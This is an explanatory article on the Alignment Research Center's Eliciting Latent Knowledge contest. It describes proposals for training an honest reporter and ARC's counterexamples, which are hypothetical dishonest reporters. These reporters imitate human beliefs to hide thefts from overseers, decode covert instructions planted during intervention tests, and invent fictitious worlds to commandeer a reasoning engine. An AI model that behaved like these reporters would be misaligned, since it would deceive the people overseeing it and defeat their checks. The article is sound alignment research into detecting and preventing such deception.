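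A designer might try to train the predictor to use a smoother code, by requiring either that the predicted footage vary smoothly with the latent state or that the state itself change smoothly over time. This would interfere with the predictor's training, which ARC wanted entrants to leave mostly alone. It also assumes that a smooth code exists, and ARC wasn't sure that one always does.

A more direct problem is that small differences in the world can cause abrupt changes in what happens. ARC gave the example of a ball whose position a few seconds from now depends abruptly on its momentum. Suppose the ball slides without friction toward a hill 20 centimeters high. It needs a speed of about 2 meters per second to cross the hill, so it slides back at 1.9 and crosses at 2.1. The honest answer to "Where will the ball be?" changes by meters when the speed changes by about 10 percent. If a screen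 hides the hill, a human simulator may give the same answer at both speeds, and so look smoother than the honest reporter.

ARC had neither seen nor been able to find a definition of continuity that avoids these problems or at least makes the direct translator smoother than the simulator, though one may exist. One commenter liked continuity as a direction to explore but argued that any definition of it requires assuming some structure in the reporter. The counterexample also doesn't show how often a real predictor would use a code in which small changes alter the meaning so much, which would have to be tested by experiment.

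The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022) returned to the theft between two frames. In that version, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake, and the picture doesn't change. Instead of comparing the answers in neighboring cases, ARC now asked whether the picture stays the same for the normal reason: the diamond's atoms keep their arrangement, so they reflect light the same way in each frame. After the swap, the picture stays the same for a different reason.

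### Penalizing the use of late results

The proposals to limit the reporter's inputs rely on the fact that a human simulator needs the footage, while a direct translator needs the intermediate results that the predictor uses to produce it. Christiano and colleagues had already tried to exploit this difference by penalizing reporters for using "downstream" variables, which the predictor computes late.

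In their version, the reporter chooses which activations to read and pays for all the computation that went into producing them. They compared this to attaching an answering component to every layer of a neural network and preferring the components attached to earlier layers. By itself, the penalty would encourage the reporter to read only the raw inputs and then redo the predictor's work. So they added a charge for the reporter's own computation. If $A$ is the set of activations that the reporter reads, training minimizes

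$$L_{\text{labels}}(R)+\lambda_1\,C_{\text{predictor}}(A)+\lambda_2\,C_{\text{reporter}}(R),$$

where the two $C$ terms count computation and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights.

The penalty works only if the predictor computes the truth before it computes what a human will believe, and the fifth of ARC's nine features allows the opposite order. Suppose the predictor simulates the vault minute by minute. In one case, a thief puts up a screen and leaves with the diamond in minute 3, and the screen tears in full view of the camera in minute 60. In another case, a robber tampers with the camera in minute 2 so that it permanently shows a safe diamond, then in minute 10 takes the diamond only if nobody can find out.

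| Case | Simulation needed to learn the truth | Simulation needed to learn what a human will believe |
|---|---|---|
| The screen tears an hour later | 3 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The robber tampers with the camera first | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

A dishonest reporter can exploit both kinds of case. Christiano and colleagues described one that answers "Yes" as soon as it finds any argument that the diamond will be in the room *or* that a human will believe it is. In the labeled training cases, what people believe is also true, so this shortcut causes no mistakes. If the shortcut ever lets the reporter stop earlier during training, the penalty favors it.

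Looking for shortcuts also takes computation, but with a very large predictor the search saves more than it uses on average. For example, if the next stage of the simulation takes a million operations and the search takes 10,000, the search saves computation on average whenever it has more than a 1% chance of making that stage unnecessary.

### Limiting how much the reporter reads

Contest entrants looked for other ways to exploit the same difference. The Alignment Research Center described four:

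- Charge the reporter for each variable it depends on.
- Train a second network, a reconstructor, to recreate parts of the footage from the activations that the reporter uses, and penalize the reporter when the reconstructor succeeds.
- Design the reporter so that it must do much of its computation after seeing only a small part of the predictor's state.
- Train many reporters on different random subsets of the activations and hope that some of them turn out honest.

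These ideas might not rule out a simulator, because it needs only enough information to tell what a person would conclude. A simulator that had to read the whole video would incur a large penalty. A minute of footage with 24 frames per second and a million pixels per frame contains 1.44 billion values, whereas the location of one diamond may depend on only a few activations.

The counterexamples depend on how the reporter gets its activations. The reporter may choose them separately in each case, it may have to use a fixed set for each question, or the designer may draw them at random. Many entries combined two or more of these methods.

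A reporter that chooses which activations to read in each case can be dishonest when a robber tampers with the camera first. Suppose three activations reveal that the camera is playing a recording, that the recording shows the diamond, and that no other clue will reach the owner. Those three are enough to predict what a person will believe. To find out what really happened, the reporter might have to follow the robber through the building, which takes 30 activations. If the reporter is penalized equally for each activation it reads, giving the answer a person would give incurs a tenth of the penalty. The same reporter may still be honest in cases where the truth takes fewer activations to find.

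A reconstructor doesn't remove this problem. It is meant to penalize reporters for reading activations that reveal the footage. But an activation that records "nobody will notice anything" could reveal a person's answer without revealing much about the individual frames. The activations that track the robber's movements might reveal far more about the frames, such as when a shadow crosses the floor, in which case the honest reporter gets the larger penalty.

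If the reporter must always read the same fixed set of activations for a given question, it can't search for a convenient clue. This would work well with a predictor that keeps information about each place in the same part of its state, as a simulation of the Game of Life does with its cells. The reporter could then answer questions about the pedestal by reading only the cells near it at the relevant time.

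However, the predictor may not store its information in such an orderly way. ARC imagined one that lists claims about the world in an internal language, in the order it detects them. The claim about the diamond might be on line 12 in one case and line 8,407 in another. If the list has 10,000 lines and the claim is equally likely to be on any of them, a reporter that always reads the same 100 lines finds it only 1% of the time.

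An index to the list would solve this, but a reporter that used it would again be choosing what to read in each case, which brings back the problem of the robber who tampers first. Fixed sets could even favor the simulator, because the predictor has to put its predicted footage where the rest of the vault's system can find it. The pixels showing the pedestal may therefore be in a known place when the facts about the diamond are not.

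### Drawing the activations at random

If the reporter is given random subsets of the predictor's activations, it can't choose which activations it sees, and no one has to know where the predictor stores each fact. With enough subsets, some should contain everything needed for translation but lack something needed for simulation. ARC replied that these subsets may be extremely rare if simulation needs far fewer activations than translation.

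A simple model shows how rare. Suppose translation needs $n$ particular activations, simulation needs $m$ different ones, and the designer keeps each activation independently with probability $p$. A subset allows translation with probability $p^n$. If the designer wants half of the subsets to allow translation, then

$$p^n=\frac{1}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=2^{-1/n}.$$

Among the subsets that allow translation, the share that block simulation is

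$$1-p^m=1-2^{-m/n}.$$

With $n=30$ and $m=3$, the designer keeps about 97.7% of the activations, and the share is $1-2^{-0.1}$, or about 7%. With $n=30{,}000$, the share falls to about 0.007%. In the table, a useful subset is one that allows translation and blocks simulation.

| Activations needed for translation | Activations needed for simulation | Share of activations kept | Share of translation-friendly subsets that block simulation | Random subsets drawn per useful one |
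|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 79.4% | 99.9% | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 30 |
| 300 | 3 | 99.8% | 0.7% | 290 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 99.998% | 0.007% | 29,000 |

The method works very well when simulation needs more activations than translation. When simulation needs fewer, the computation required grows with the ratio between the two. If training one reporter takes 10% as much computation as training the predictor, as an organizer had guessed, training 30 separate reporters would take three times as much as training the predictor, and training 29,000 would take 2,900 times as much.

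Keeping fewer activations barely helps. It blocks simulation more often, but it also blocks translation more often. In the case of 30 and 3, useful subsets make up

$$p^{30}(1-p^3)$$

of all the subsets. This is 3.3% when half of them allow translation, and no other choice of $p$ raises it above about 3.5%.

The model also favors the entrants by assuming that the two reporters need entirely different activations. If the three activations needed for simulation are among the 30 needed for translation, no subset is useful. The model also assumes only one way to simulate. If the predictor keeps the same information in a second set of three activations, a subset has to break both sets to block simulation, and the 6.7% falls to about 0.45%.

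A designer could do better by keeping or dropping related activations together. Suppose one block of the network contains everything needed for simulation and another contains everything needed for translation. If the designer keeps each block with probability one half, a quarter of the subsets are useful, even when translation needs 30,000 activations. ARC acknowledged that cleverer patterns like this might be stronger, but thought the same counterexamples would defeat them. For instance, the breaker can put both kinds of information in the same block, or have the predictor store them in different places each time.

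### Compressing the predictor's state

Selecting activations is a crude way to remove information, because a single activation can reflect both the facts about the vault and what the camera shows. The compression proposals instead use a trained compressor, which reads the whole latent state $z$ and produces a shorter state $Z$. The reporter sees only $Z$ and the question.

The compressed state should contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, $S$, but not enough for a reconstructor to recreate the footage. The designer can encourage this by rewarding the compressor for making $Z$ small, by penalizing it when the reconstructor succeeds, or both. One way to write the loss is

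$$L_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{size}(Z)+\mu\,\mathrm{success}(Z),$$

where $\mathrm{success}(Z)$ measures how well the reconstructor does, and either weight can be zero.

For example, the answers to 200 yes-or-no questions fit into 200 bits, while an uncompressed minute of footage takes billions of bits. A reporter with 200 bits about the vault couldn't search the video for a flicker or a crooked edge, as a careful person would. It wouldn't have all the detail the person saw, so it would have trouble predicting when the person would be fooled. The entrants could then hope honest answers would do best in training.

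ARC's counterexample moves the human simulation into the compressor, which still has access to everything. The compressor computes the probability a person would assign to each possible set of answers to $S$ after watching the footage. It then encodes the answers in as few bits as possible, and the reporter only has to decode them.

To see how such a code works, suppose there are two yes-or-no questions, which allow four sets of answers. The simulated person gives these sets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Labeling every set with two bits would take 2 bits each time. A better code gives likely answers shorter labels, such as 0, 10, 110 and 111. Its average length is

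$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{4}\cdot 2+\frac{1}{8}\cdot 3+\frac{1}{8}\cdot 3=1.75\ \text{bits}.$$

The code contains only answers to the chosen questions, so a reconstructor can infer only what follows from those answers. The code therefore does well on both measures the designer might use, but it copies the person's mistakes. When a perfect screen hides an empty pedestal, the code indicates to the reporter that the diamond is there.

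ARC argued that this code would be substantially better than any that left the translation to the reporter, because it can discard everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a person. If the reporter needs 30 16-bit activations to work out whether the diamond is there, the compressed state must include 480 bits for that question alone, whereas the answer itself takes at most one bit.

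An honest compressor could avoid this disadvantage by doing the translation itself and passing on the true answers, which are about as short as a person's mistaken ones. Honest and dishonest compressors would then differ little in the size of their compressed states. Whether training produced an honest or a dishonest one would depend largely on whether translating or simulating was easier to compute.

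### How strong is the case against compression?

ARC wasn't sure a compressor could carry out the counterexample in a realistic amount of time. The most naive method lists every possible world to work out how probable a person would consider each set of answers. Just 300 independent yes-or-no facts about the vault allow $2^{300}$ worlds, about $2\times10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

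A real compressor would have to approximate the best code. The proposal could succeed if direct translation is the best practical approximation, but there might be a quicker one based on what people believe. ARC knew of settings in which tricks make it possible to approximate the best code with little computation, but it counted the existence of such a trick here as a further pessimistic assumption. It also acknowledged that compression "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

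Compression is therefore in a better position than the proposals based on continuity or on reading fewer activations. The counterexamples to those proposals need only a predictor that thinks in sentences or a robber who tampers with the camera first, and both are easy to imagine in full. The case against compression also needs a fast dishonest code, which ARC didn't construct. Showing that no such code exists would remove the known objection. But ARC's doubt isn't evidence that direct translation is the best approximation, and the entrants needed an argument for that to meet the worst-case standard.

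ARC expected that, in practice, the best compressor would use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. Such a compressor might answer most questions correctly and still fail to protect the diamond. If a plan does its damage in a place where the compressor imitates people, the reporter will describe the result as safe, and the vault's search may choose that plan because it is rated highly.

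## Can the predictor's structure or training history keep a reporter honest?

The remaining three families of prize-winning proposals rely less on restricting the reporter. Abram Demski proposed altering the predictor's state and checking that the reporter's other answers changed sensibly. In three separate entries, Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed training a series of reporters as the predictor gradually became stronger. In the last family, the predictor hands part of its work to an AI that reasons in human terms.

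### Matching causes and effects

Demski started from the idea that two models match if they respond in the same way to the same change. In *ELK Thought Dump*, he gave the example of a hurricane simulation. If a programmer changes the air pressure at one point in the simulation, the effects spread through the program much as they would through a real storm. If every predictor worked like this, a designer could find the part that models a hurricane by looking for values that affect each other as the parts of a hurricane do.

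But a predictor may also reason backward. For example, it might learn that the pedestal is empty at noon and infer that a thief came in the morning. Inside the predictor, the value for noon affects the value for the morning, although in the vault the morning theft caused the pedestal to be empty at noon. Demski concluded that the designer should compare the effects of a change as the predictor represents them with the effects a person would expect. The designer needs a reporter to interpret the predictor's representation, so the test has to include the reporter.

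The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the test as a sequence of steps:

1. The designer takes a case from the data, and a person asks the reporter about it.
2. The person, or a random choice, picks a question $q$ and a different answer $a$. For example, what if the diamond had been in the thief's pack?
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's latent state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
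4. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed values.
5. The reporter answers other questions about the new state, and a person judges whether those answers are plausible.

If "smallest" means changing the fewest values, step 3 looks for the change $\Delta$ to the state $z$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(z+\Delta,q)=a,$$

where $R$ is the reporter and $\lVert\Delta\rVert_0$ counts the changed values.

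Suppose the vault is safe, and a person asks what would follow if a thief had taken the diamond in minute 3. For a direct translator, the search changes the values that record the diamond's location, perhaps 30 of them. The predictor then computes the consequences. The scale under the pedestal reads zero, the later footage shows an empty pedestal, and everything before minute 3 stays the same.

A human simulator relies on the footage, so the search has to edit the footage to change the simulator's answer. If the pedestal fills 10,000 pixels and the camera records 24 frames per second, editing one second changes 240,000 values. The predictor computes the later frames from the state of the vault, where the diamond is still safe, so the diamond reappears a second later. The simulator then reports that the diamond vanished and came back, which a person can reject as implausible.

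The person can also ask for a theft that leaves the footage unchanged. A plain simulator's answers depend only on the footage, so it cannot report this theft, whatever else changes in the state. Christiano and colleagues had tried to get labels for such cases from a trusted operator, who had to think of a trick and carry it out. In Demski's test, the person only has to stipulate that the theft happened, so it can be one that no human could plan.

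For this to work, the reporter must not know what the person has stipulated. Demski therefore wanted the reporter to answer each question separately by examining the altered predictor, without learning what had changed or how it had answered earlier questions. Otherwise, it could simulate a person who has agreed to suppose that the diamond is gone.

People may also be wrong about what causes what, and a good predictor may model the causes more accurately. Demski proposed averaging the penalty over all the causal explanations that people consider possible. For example, suppose people think there is an 80% chance that the alarm locks the door and a 20% chance that locking the door sets off the alarm. If the penalty for a mismatch is 1 point, a reporter whose answers fit only the first explanation gets an average penalty of 0.2, and one whose answers fit only the second gets 0.8. The penalty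 is evidence about the reporter's quality, but a truthful reporter can still get the larger penalty if people favor the wrong explanation.

### Changing the wrong part of the predictor

The test is easiest to carry out if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. The search then only has to change those variables, and the change has a clear meaning. ARC thought a fixed set isn't possible in general, because a predictor may store the same kind of fact in a different place each time.

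A small change can then alter what the reporter reads without altering the predictor's picture of the vault. Suppose the predictor keeps a long list of claims and an index of where each one is. The claim about the diamond is indexed at line 8,407. If the search changes that entry to line 212, which holds the claim that a coffee cup is in the kitchen, the reporter may answer that the diamond is in the kitchen. This very small change produces the requested answer, but the predictor still has the diamond on the pedestal. Recomputing therefore doesn't produce the consequences of moving the diamond, and even an honest reporter would fail the plausibility check.

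ARC considered several ways to define the change when answers have no fixed location, and didn't think any of them worked.

### A change that carries instructions

A dishonest reporter can also use the test to receive instructions. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter monitors a fixed part of the predictor's computation, called the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human as usual. If the signal looks altered, the reporter treats the alteration as a code describing an imaginary situation, then simulates a person who looks at the footage and answers questions about that situation.

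For example, suppose there are 1,024 situations that the person might ask about, and number 613 is "a thief took the diamond in minute 3, and the footage didn't change". Writing 613 into the signal takes 10 binary digits, so the search has to change at most 10 values. The reporter reads 613 and answers as if the theft had happened, saying that the diamond is gone even though nothing about the diamond has changed in the predictor. If asked about the scale, it answers that the scale reads zero, because that is what a person would conclude.

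The dishonest reporter now does better than the honest one at every stage. It needs 10 changed values, compared with 30 for the direct translator, so the search selects the change to the signal. Its other answers pass the check because it produces them by simulating the kind of person who does the checking. After the test, when the signal is normal, the reporter again answers that a perfectly hidden theft never happened.

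Demski had found much the same problem himself. In his version, the reporter mostly ignores the predictor but uses one section of it to leave notes about the changes people have asked for. He pointed out that this would look suspicious, because the reporter would read the same section for every question. He wondered whether a designer could use that to repair the proposal.

A penalty for always reading the same section of the predictor would catch the simplest version of the trick. But as one reader of the proposal noted, the reporter could spread its notes throughout the predictor. An honest reporter might also have good reason to read the same place every time, such as the index to a list of claims. The penalty also conflicts with the earlier proposals that required a reporter to read a fixed set of activations, because it treats reading a fixed place as a sign of dishonesty.

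The designer could perhaps change only the predictor's inputs. This would stop the search from writing a code directly into the middle of the computation, since every later value would follow from some possible input. A reader who had studied the proposal saw no reason why it wouldn't work, apart from the known problems, but expected it to need larger changes. One of those problems is that the reporter could still read a code from a few unimportant pixels at the start of the footage.

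If the reporter proposes the change, a human simulator could make a larger change than necessary. For example, when asked for a hidden theft, it could supply a state in which the thief is in plain view, then correctly report what the camera shows. A separate search for the smallest change avoids this, but only if it can find that change in a very large state.

One commenter suggested a cruder test: corrupt a few activations at random and see whether the reporter's answers change. The commenter thought that a reporter whose answers stayed the same was more likely to be imitating people or lying. Random corruption can't carry coded instructions, but an honest reporter's answers also needn't change if the corrupted values are unrelated to the question.

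Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, already used related methods. McGrath, who had worked on how the game-playing system AlphaZero represents human concepts, thought work on ELK often reinvented existing techniques, including causal interchange interventions. In these, a researcher copies some activations from a network's run on one input into its run on another and checks whether the output changes as expected. The copied values come from a real run, so the researcher doesn't have to search for an artificial state. Demski's test is more ambitious because it requires situations that may never have occurred in any run.

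### Keeping an honest reporter honest

Demski's test applies to a finished predictor, however strange its concepts are. Shiller, Barnes and Thomas, and Patel proposed starting earlier, with a predictor simple enough that honesty is the easiest way to answer questions. The designer trains a sequence of predictors $M_1,M_2,\ldots,M_N$, each slightly more complex than the one before, with reporters $R_1,R_2,\ldots,R_N$. The designer penalizes the difference between each reporter and its predecessor instead of the complexity of the final reporter.

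When the predictor is small enough, a direct translator may be the simpler or faster reporter, so training should find one at the start. Each later step only has to adapt that translator to a slightly different predictor. Switching to simulation would require adding a model of human reasoning, which is a change of at least some fixed size however small the step is. With small enough steps, adapting the translator should always be the smaller change.

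ARC noted that this idea resembles an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers. On this view, developers can make a system honest early in training, and it will stay honest because small updates are enough to preserve honesty, while becoming dishonest would take a larger one.

Some invented numbers show how much this could achieve. Suppose a complete human simulator takes 10,000 bits to describe. The first translator takes 2,000 bits, and each of the next 29 updates adds 500. By the thirtieth predictor, the translator takes

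$$2{,}000+29\times 500=16{,}500\ \text{bits}.$$

A designer who trained a reporter for the thirtieth predictor from scratch, with a penalty on complexity, would get the simulator, because it takes 10,000 bits and the honest reporter takes 16,500. In the sequence, however, each step requires only a 500-bit update to keep the reporter honest, compared with 10,000 bits to switch to the simulator, so the reporter stays honest even after honesty has become the more complex option overall.

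The sequence may be expensive to train. If each of the 30 predictors cost 5% more than the one before, training them all separately would cost about 16 times as much as training the last one alone. Taking the predictors from successive stages of a single training run would avoid most of this expense but give the designer less control over how much changed from one predictor to the next.

### A new way to predict the Game of Life

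ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally different way of predicting the world, which ARC called a mode. ARC's example was the Game of Life, the grid of live and dead cells in which Christiano and colleagues had compared the two reporters. One mode tracks objects such as gliders, patterns of five live cells that move diagonally, while the other tracks individual cells.

Christiano and colleagues listed the objects that people in this universe might recognize from changes in the number of live cells. One has size 4 and stays still, another has size 3 and moves back and forth, and a third has size 13 and moves in a straight line. When two objects collide, they become an "active" region that grows and shrinks unpredictably. In their list, an active region turns into the still object in 5% of steps and sends out a glider in 2%.

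The two modes can reach the same answer in very different ways. Christiano and colleagues asked where a glider at position (4, 10) at time 30 would be at time 34. A model of objects adds 1 to each coordinate to get (5, 11). A model of cells applies the rules to every cell four times, which takes 4 million updates for a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and produces the same five-cell pattern one square further along the diagonal. After a collision, the model of objects can only give probabilities, but the model of cells can compute exactly what happens if it has the position of every live cell.

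Now suppose that the early predictors follow objects, as people do, and a later one begins to follow cells as well. There may be no useful model halfway between the two, but the predictor can still introduce the new mode gradually by averaging their forecasts. Suppose the model of objects gives a 90% chance that a glider will survive, and the model of cells, which has noticed something in the glider's path, gives 10%. If the new mode has a weight of 1%, the combined forecast is

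$$0.99\times 90\%+0.01\times 10\%=89.2\%.$$

The forecast has barely changed, but the translator now needs a way to recognize objects in a grid of cells. A glider is easy to recognize because it has only five cells, but the breaker can choose much larger objects. An object that fills 100 by 150 cells takes 15,000 bits to store at one bit per cell.

| Step | Cost of staying honest | Cost of adding simulation | Cheaper choice |
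|---|---|---|---|
| First predictor, which follows objects | 2,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Honesty |
| Each of the next 29 predictors | 500 bits | 10,000 bits | Honesty |
| Predictor that also follows cells | 15,000 bits | 10,000 bits | Simulation |

Smaller steps don't help with the last row. If the designer halves each step, an ordinary update might take 250 bits instead of 500, but recognizing the large object still takes 15,000.

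The new mode's small initial influence doesn't help either. The reporter can ignore the new mode for a while and get some answers wrong. Suppose the penalty for those wrong answers is 20,000 bits multiplied by the new mode's weight. At a weight of 1%, the penalty is 200 bits, so the reporter does nothing. At 50%, the penalty is 10,000 bits, and adding a human simulator becomes worthwhile. Translating the new mode would not become worthwhile until its weight reached 75%, and by then the reporter already has a simulator that gives the right answers in training.

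ARC expected the reporter to mix two behaviors. It might translate honestly when the predictor represents a fact in the old way and simulate a human when the predictor uses the new way. Someone who tested the reporter on thefts that the old mode could predict would find it honest, even though it missed more sophisticated thefts that only the new mode could predict.

ARC also considered a case in which the proposal might still work. A predictor might use the model of objects for most of the grid and switch to cells when it needs more detail in an important region. To switch, it needs its own translator from gliders to cells. If it developed this translator gradually, the reporter might be able to adapt gradually too.

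The breaker can reply that the predictor would do better without an internal translator. The case already assumes that translation is more complex than either way of predicting. If a translator takes 15,000 bits, the predictor may improve its forecasts more by using those bits for the model of cells, until that model replaces the old one entirely. ARC thought this further assumption was easy to make, but it would fail for any predictor that benefits enough from switching between levels of detail.

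### Reporting to the previous predictor

After ARC published the results, a commenter suggested translating from each predictor to the one before it, with people involved only at the end. The designer would train a network to work out the activations of $M_{N-1}$ from those of the strongest predictor, $M_N$, treating each activation as the answer to a question. Other networks would continue the translation down to $M_1$, and an ordinary reporter would then put the activations of $M_1$ into human terms.

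The designer can read the weaker predictor's activations directly, without asking people for labels. The commenter also thought that training would favor simulation less. A network could still learn to work out what $M_{N-1}$ would believe instead of translating what $M_N$ knows, but $M_{N-1}$ is only slightly simpler than $M_N$, so simulating it saves much less than simulating a person.

The training data causes a problem when the stronger predictor, $M_{20}$, detects something that the weaker one, $M_{19}$, misses. If $M_{19}$ misses a theft, its activations represent a safe diamond, and a network that reproduces them exactly has learned to repeat the mistake. The designer could train only on cases in which the two predictors agree, but translation and simulation give the same results there, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale.

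Small errors would also accumulate along the chain. If each of 29 translations preserved a fact 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, the fact would survive all of them about 75% of the time.

The commenter identified a counterexample similar to ARC's. Extra complexity might barely improve several predictors in a row, then suddenly help the next one. Simulating the previous predictor could then be simpler than translating into its terms. The commenter thought that training the networks with P's Bayesian method, in which a generator produces a state to fit each answer, might reduce this problem, but didn't work out how.

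Another commenter suggested in passing that a designer might delay the new mode with gradient starvation, which happens when a network learns one useful pattern so well that further training does little to teach it others. The delay would only have to last until the AI could reflect on its values and help preserve them in its successor. But if the new mode makes better predictions, delaying it makes the predictor worse.

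### Letting the predictor use human reasoning

In the last prize-winning strategy, honest translation helps the predictor make its forecast. The predictor works on a case for some time and reaches a state $S$. The reporter translates $S$ into a state $S'$ in the human's model of the world. A separate AI, which ARC called the human-inference-engine, reasons from $S'$ in human terms, possibly much better than any person could. The reporter translates the result back, and the predictor combines it with $S$ to finish its forecast.

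A human simulator doesn't help here, because to produce $S'$ it has to compute what a person would conclude, which is the reasoning the engine was supposed to do. A direct translator can pass on what the predictor has inferred and let the engine continue from there. For example, if the predictor has inferred that a thief cut the power to one corridor, the engine could infer what the guards will do. If this saves computation, training the predictor to be efficient also trains the reporter to be honest.

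This assumes that human concepts help with at least part of the predictor's task, which may not be true in ARC's hardest cases.

Even where the engine is useful, the reporter may get more useful computation from it by describing a false situation. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long computation, $C$, unrelated to guards or diamonds. The reporter can describe a fictitious vault in which a computer is running $C$ and its output will decide whether the door opens. To predict whether the door opens, the engine has to work out $C$. The reporter translates the answer back, and the predictor uses it to forecast what happens in the real vault.

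The story doesn't need to include a computer. A lamp that lights unless two switches are both on works like a NAND gate, a basic component of computer chips. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates, so a story with enough lamps and switches can set the engine any calculation a circuit can perform.

Suppose the engine can do 1,000 units of work in each case.

| What the reporter describes | Engine's work that helps the predictor |
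|---|---|
| What a person would believe | 0 units, because the predictor has already done the reasoning |
| What is really happening | 300 units |
| A fictitious vault with a computer running $C$ | 950 units |

The figures are invented, but they follow ARC's argument. If the predictor can choose any computation, and the engine spends nearly all its time on that computation, then running the fictitious world is close to the best possible use of the engine. Rewarding the predictor for efficiency then favors a reporter whose descriptions have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

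The designer would presumably still train the reporter on human answers in easy cases, where a person can see that there is no computer in the corner. The reporter could avoid contradicting those answers by putting the computer inside a sealed cupboard, or by telling its stories only in cases without labels. A designer could also limit the time the engine spends on any one object, which would lower the 950 units. To restore honesty, the limit would have to bring that number below 300 while still letting the engine do useful work on the real vault.

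### What the breaker has to assume

ARC presented all three families as prize-winning strategies, so it presumably thought defeating each one required a substantive new assumption. ARC didn't rank the families, but the assumptions differ considerably in strength.

The fictitious world seems to need the weakest assumptions. It doesn't depend on how the predictor stores its knowledge, and any human model rich enough to describe the real world can also describe a computer. The breaker mainly has to assume that the engine takes the description at face value and that running $C$ saves more work than an honest description does.

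The signal counterexample requires slightly more than a human simulator that is simpler than a direct translator, which ARC's list already allows. The breaker also needs a predictor that stores its facts in no fixed place. Otherwise, the designer could require each answer to depend only on its own few variables, which would stop every answer from using the signal.

Defeating a sequence of reporters requires the most conditions. The predictor must acquire a new mode with no useful intermediate stages, translating that mode must be harder than adding a human simulator, and an internal translator must not help the predictor enough to justify including it. If any of these conditions fails, an honest reporter may remain the easiest choice at every step.

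That order might differ for a system that someone actually trains. The reporters that defeat the other two strategies need elaborate schemes, one for reading coded instructions and one for inventing worlds that do useful computation, and nobody showed that ordinary training would find either. A sequence of reporters can fail without such a scheme, because it fails if training takes the easier of two updates even once.

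## How hard did the problem look afterwards?

By March 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a counterexample to every main family of proposals, though some were firmer than others. Its researchers had neither solved ELK nor shown it to be impossible. They were fairly upbeat when a reader asked for their overall view in the comments on the results.

### What the organizers concluded

In *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, Xu, who wrote ARC's report with two others, described ELK as a problem that ARC didn't know how to solve but thought it was making rapid progress on. He meant that ARC was still finding new proposals and new counterexamples, and hoped to reach a proposal with no counterexamples. ARC had been working on ELK for about nine months, since roughly the middle of 2021. He thought this was long enough to mostly rule out a "simple trick", but ARC hadn't run into anything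 like a core obstruction and still had several ideas to pursue.

An organizer in the same discussion put the chance of a full worst-case solution at maybe one in three. Before the contest, Christiano had put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. If that organizer was Christiano, he had become less optimistic; otherwise, the figures may only show that colleagues disagreed.

A drop from a half to a third would be a large response to a failed search. Let $q$ be the chance that the search would miss a solution that does exist. Someone who starts at 50% should then move to

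$$\frac{0.5\,q}{0.5\,q+0.5}=\frac{q}{1+q},$$

which is one third only if $q$ is one half. That gives ARC and its entrants an even chance of finding any solution there was to find. If they had only a 10% chance of finding it, the estimate should have fallen to about 47%.

The organizer didn't expect ARC to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason why no solution could exist. ARC had core intuitions about why ELK ought to be possible. It would probably keep going until someone showed those intuitions were flawed, or it had worked for a long time without tangible progress.

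Some older arguments were also unsettled. ARC's report had considered penalizing reporters whose answers don't fit together in the way people expect. Lukas Finnveden questioned the counterexample to this proposal, a reporter that simulates a model slightly better than the human's. If the human's model has $N$ nodes and the predictor has $10^{12}N$, this intermediate model might have only $2N$. Xu thought this reporter would be slightly less consistent than a direct translator but much simpler and faster, so training could still select it. For example, if the intermediate reporter has a complexity penalty of 10 and a consistency loss of 2, and the translator has 100 and 0, the translator's total is lower only when the designer multiplies the consistency loss by more than 45.

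Finnveden didn't see why doubling the size of the human's model would remove most of the discrepancies when the predictor was a trillion times larger. Xu replied that the predictor wouldn't forecast much better than the intermediate model, and that a rough guess at how its probabilities differ from a person's would be enough to hide most of the suspicious patterns. He also doubted that a designer could put consistency ahead of everything else, because people are systematically wrong about some correlations, so a truthful reporter might look *less* consistent. Finnveden asked whether ARC would have any counterexample left if someone fixed that problem. ARC had never claimed to have firmly refuted the strategy.

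### What the convergence shows

Before the contest, Christiano and colleagues believed there were "many promising and unexplored approaches" to ELK. But most entries explored approaches ARC had also considered. One reader asked whether this overlap had changed ARC's outlook.

It should have, if the entrants were thinking independently. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next item drawn from a population belongs to a kind not seen before. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of items drawn. ARC's published list has 29 entries, and two families, those of Sam Marks and Abram Demski, have a single entry each. The chance that the next prize-worthy entry would start a new family is then about

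$$\frac{2}{29}\approx 7\%.$$

ARC named nobody for the seventh strategy. If it came from one more entrant, the figure is 3 in 30, or 10%. On this reading, the contest had found most of what there was to find.

But the entrants weren't independent. They had read the same report, had to address the same nine features, and got the same advice from ARC about where to look. Much smaller influences could matter too, such as the comment by Viteri that helped Dalrymple reach his idea. So the 7% is at best an estimate of how often a reader of ARC's report would come up with something new. It doesn't show what people with a different starting point would have found.

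The sorting also made the entries look more alike. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) grouped entries into families by their counterexamples, so two quite different ideas with the same weakness count as convergence. The entrant who proposed running the reporter in reverse, probably P, complained that ARC had filed the proposal with an idea it didn't resemble. An organizer explained that ARC had put it with the reporters that are useful to another AI and had been inconsistent about listing people more than once, then admitted misremembering the proposal.

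The convergence is therefore decent evidence that ARC had covered the natural approaches from its own starting point, but much weaker evidence about how hard the problem is. Christiano and colleagues had noted that many researchers had pointed to similar problems over the previous ten years. It is not very surprising that a two-month contest didn't solve the problem.

### Does the worst-case standard exclude the best routes?

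One commenter thought ARC's refusal to relax the problem was a mistake that "locks out the most promising directions". Many different models generally fit the same training data equally well. The commenter argued that only some assumption about structure can settle which one training produces, and a strategy that has to work for every possible model can't make one.

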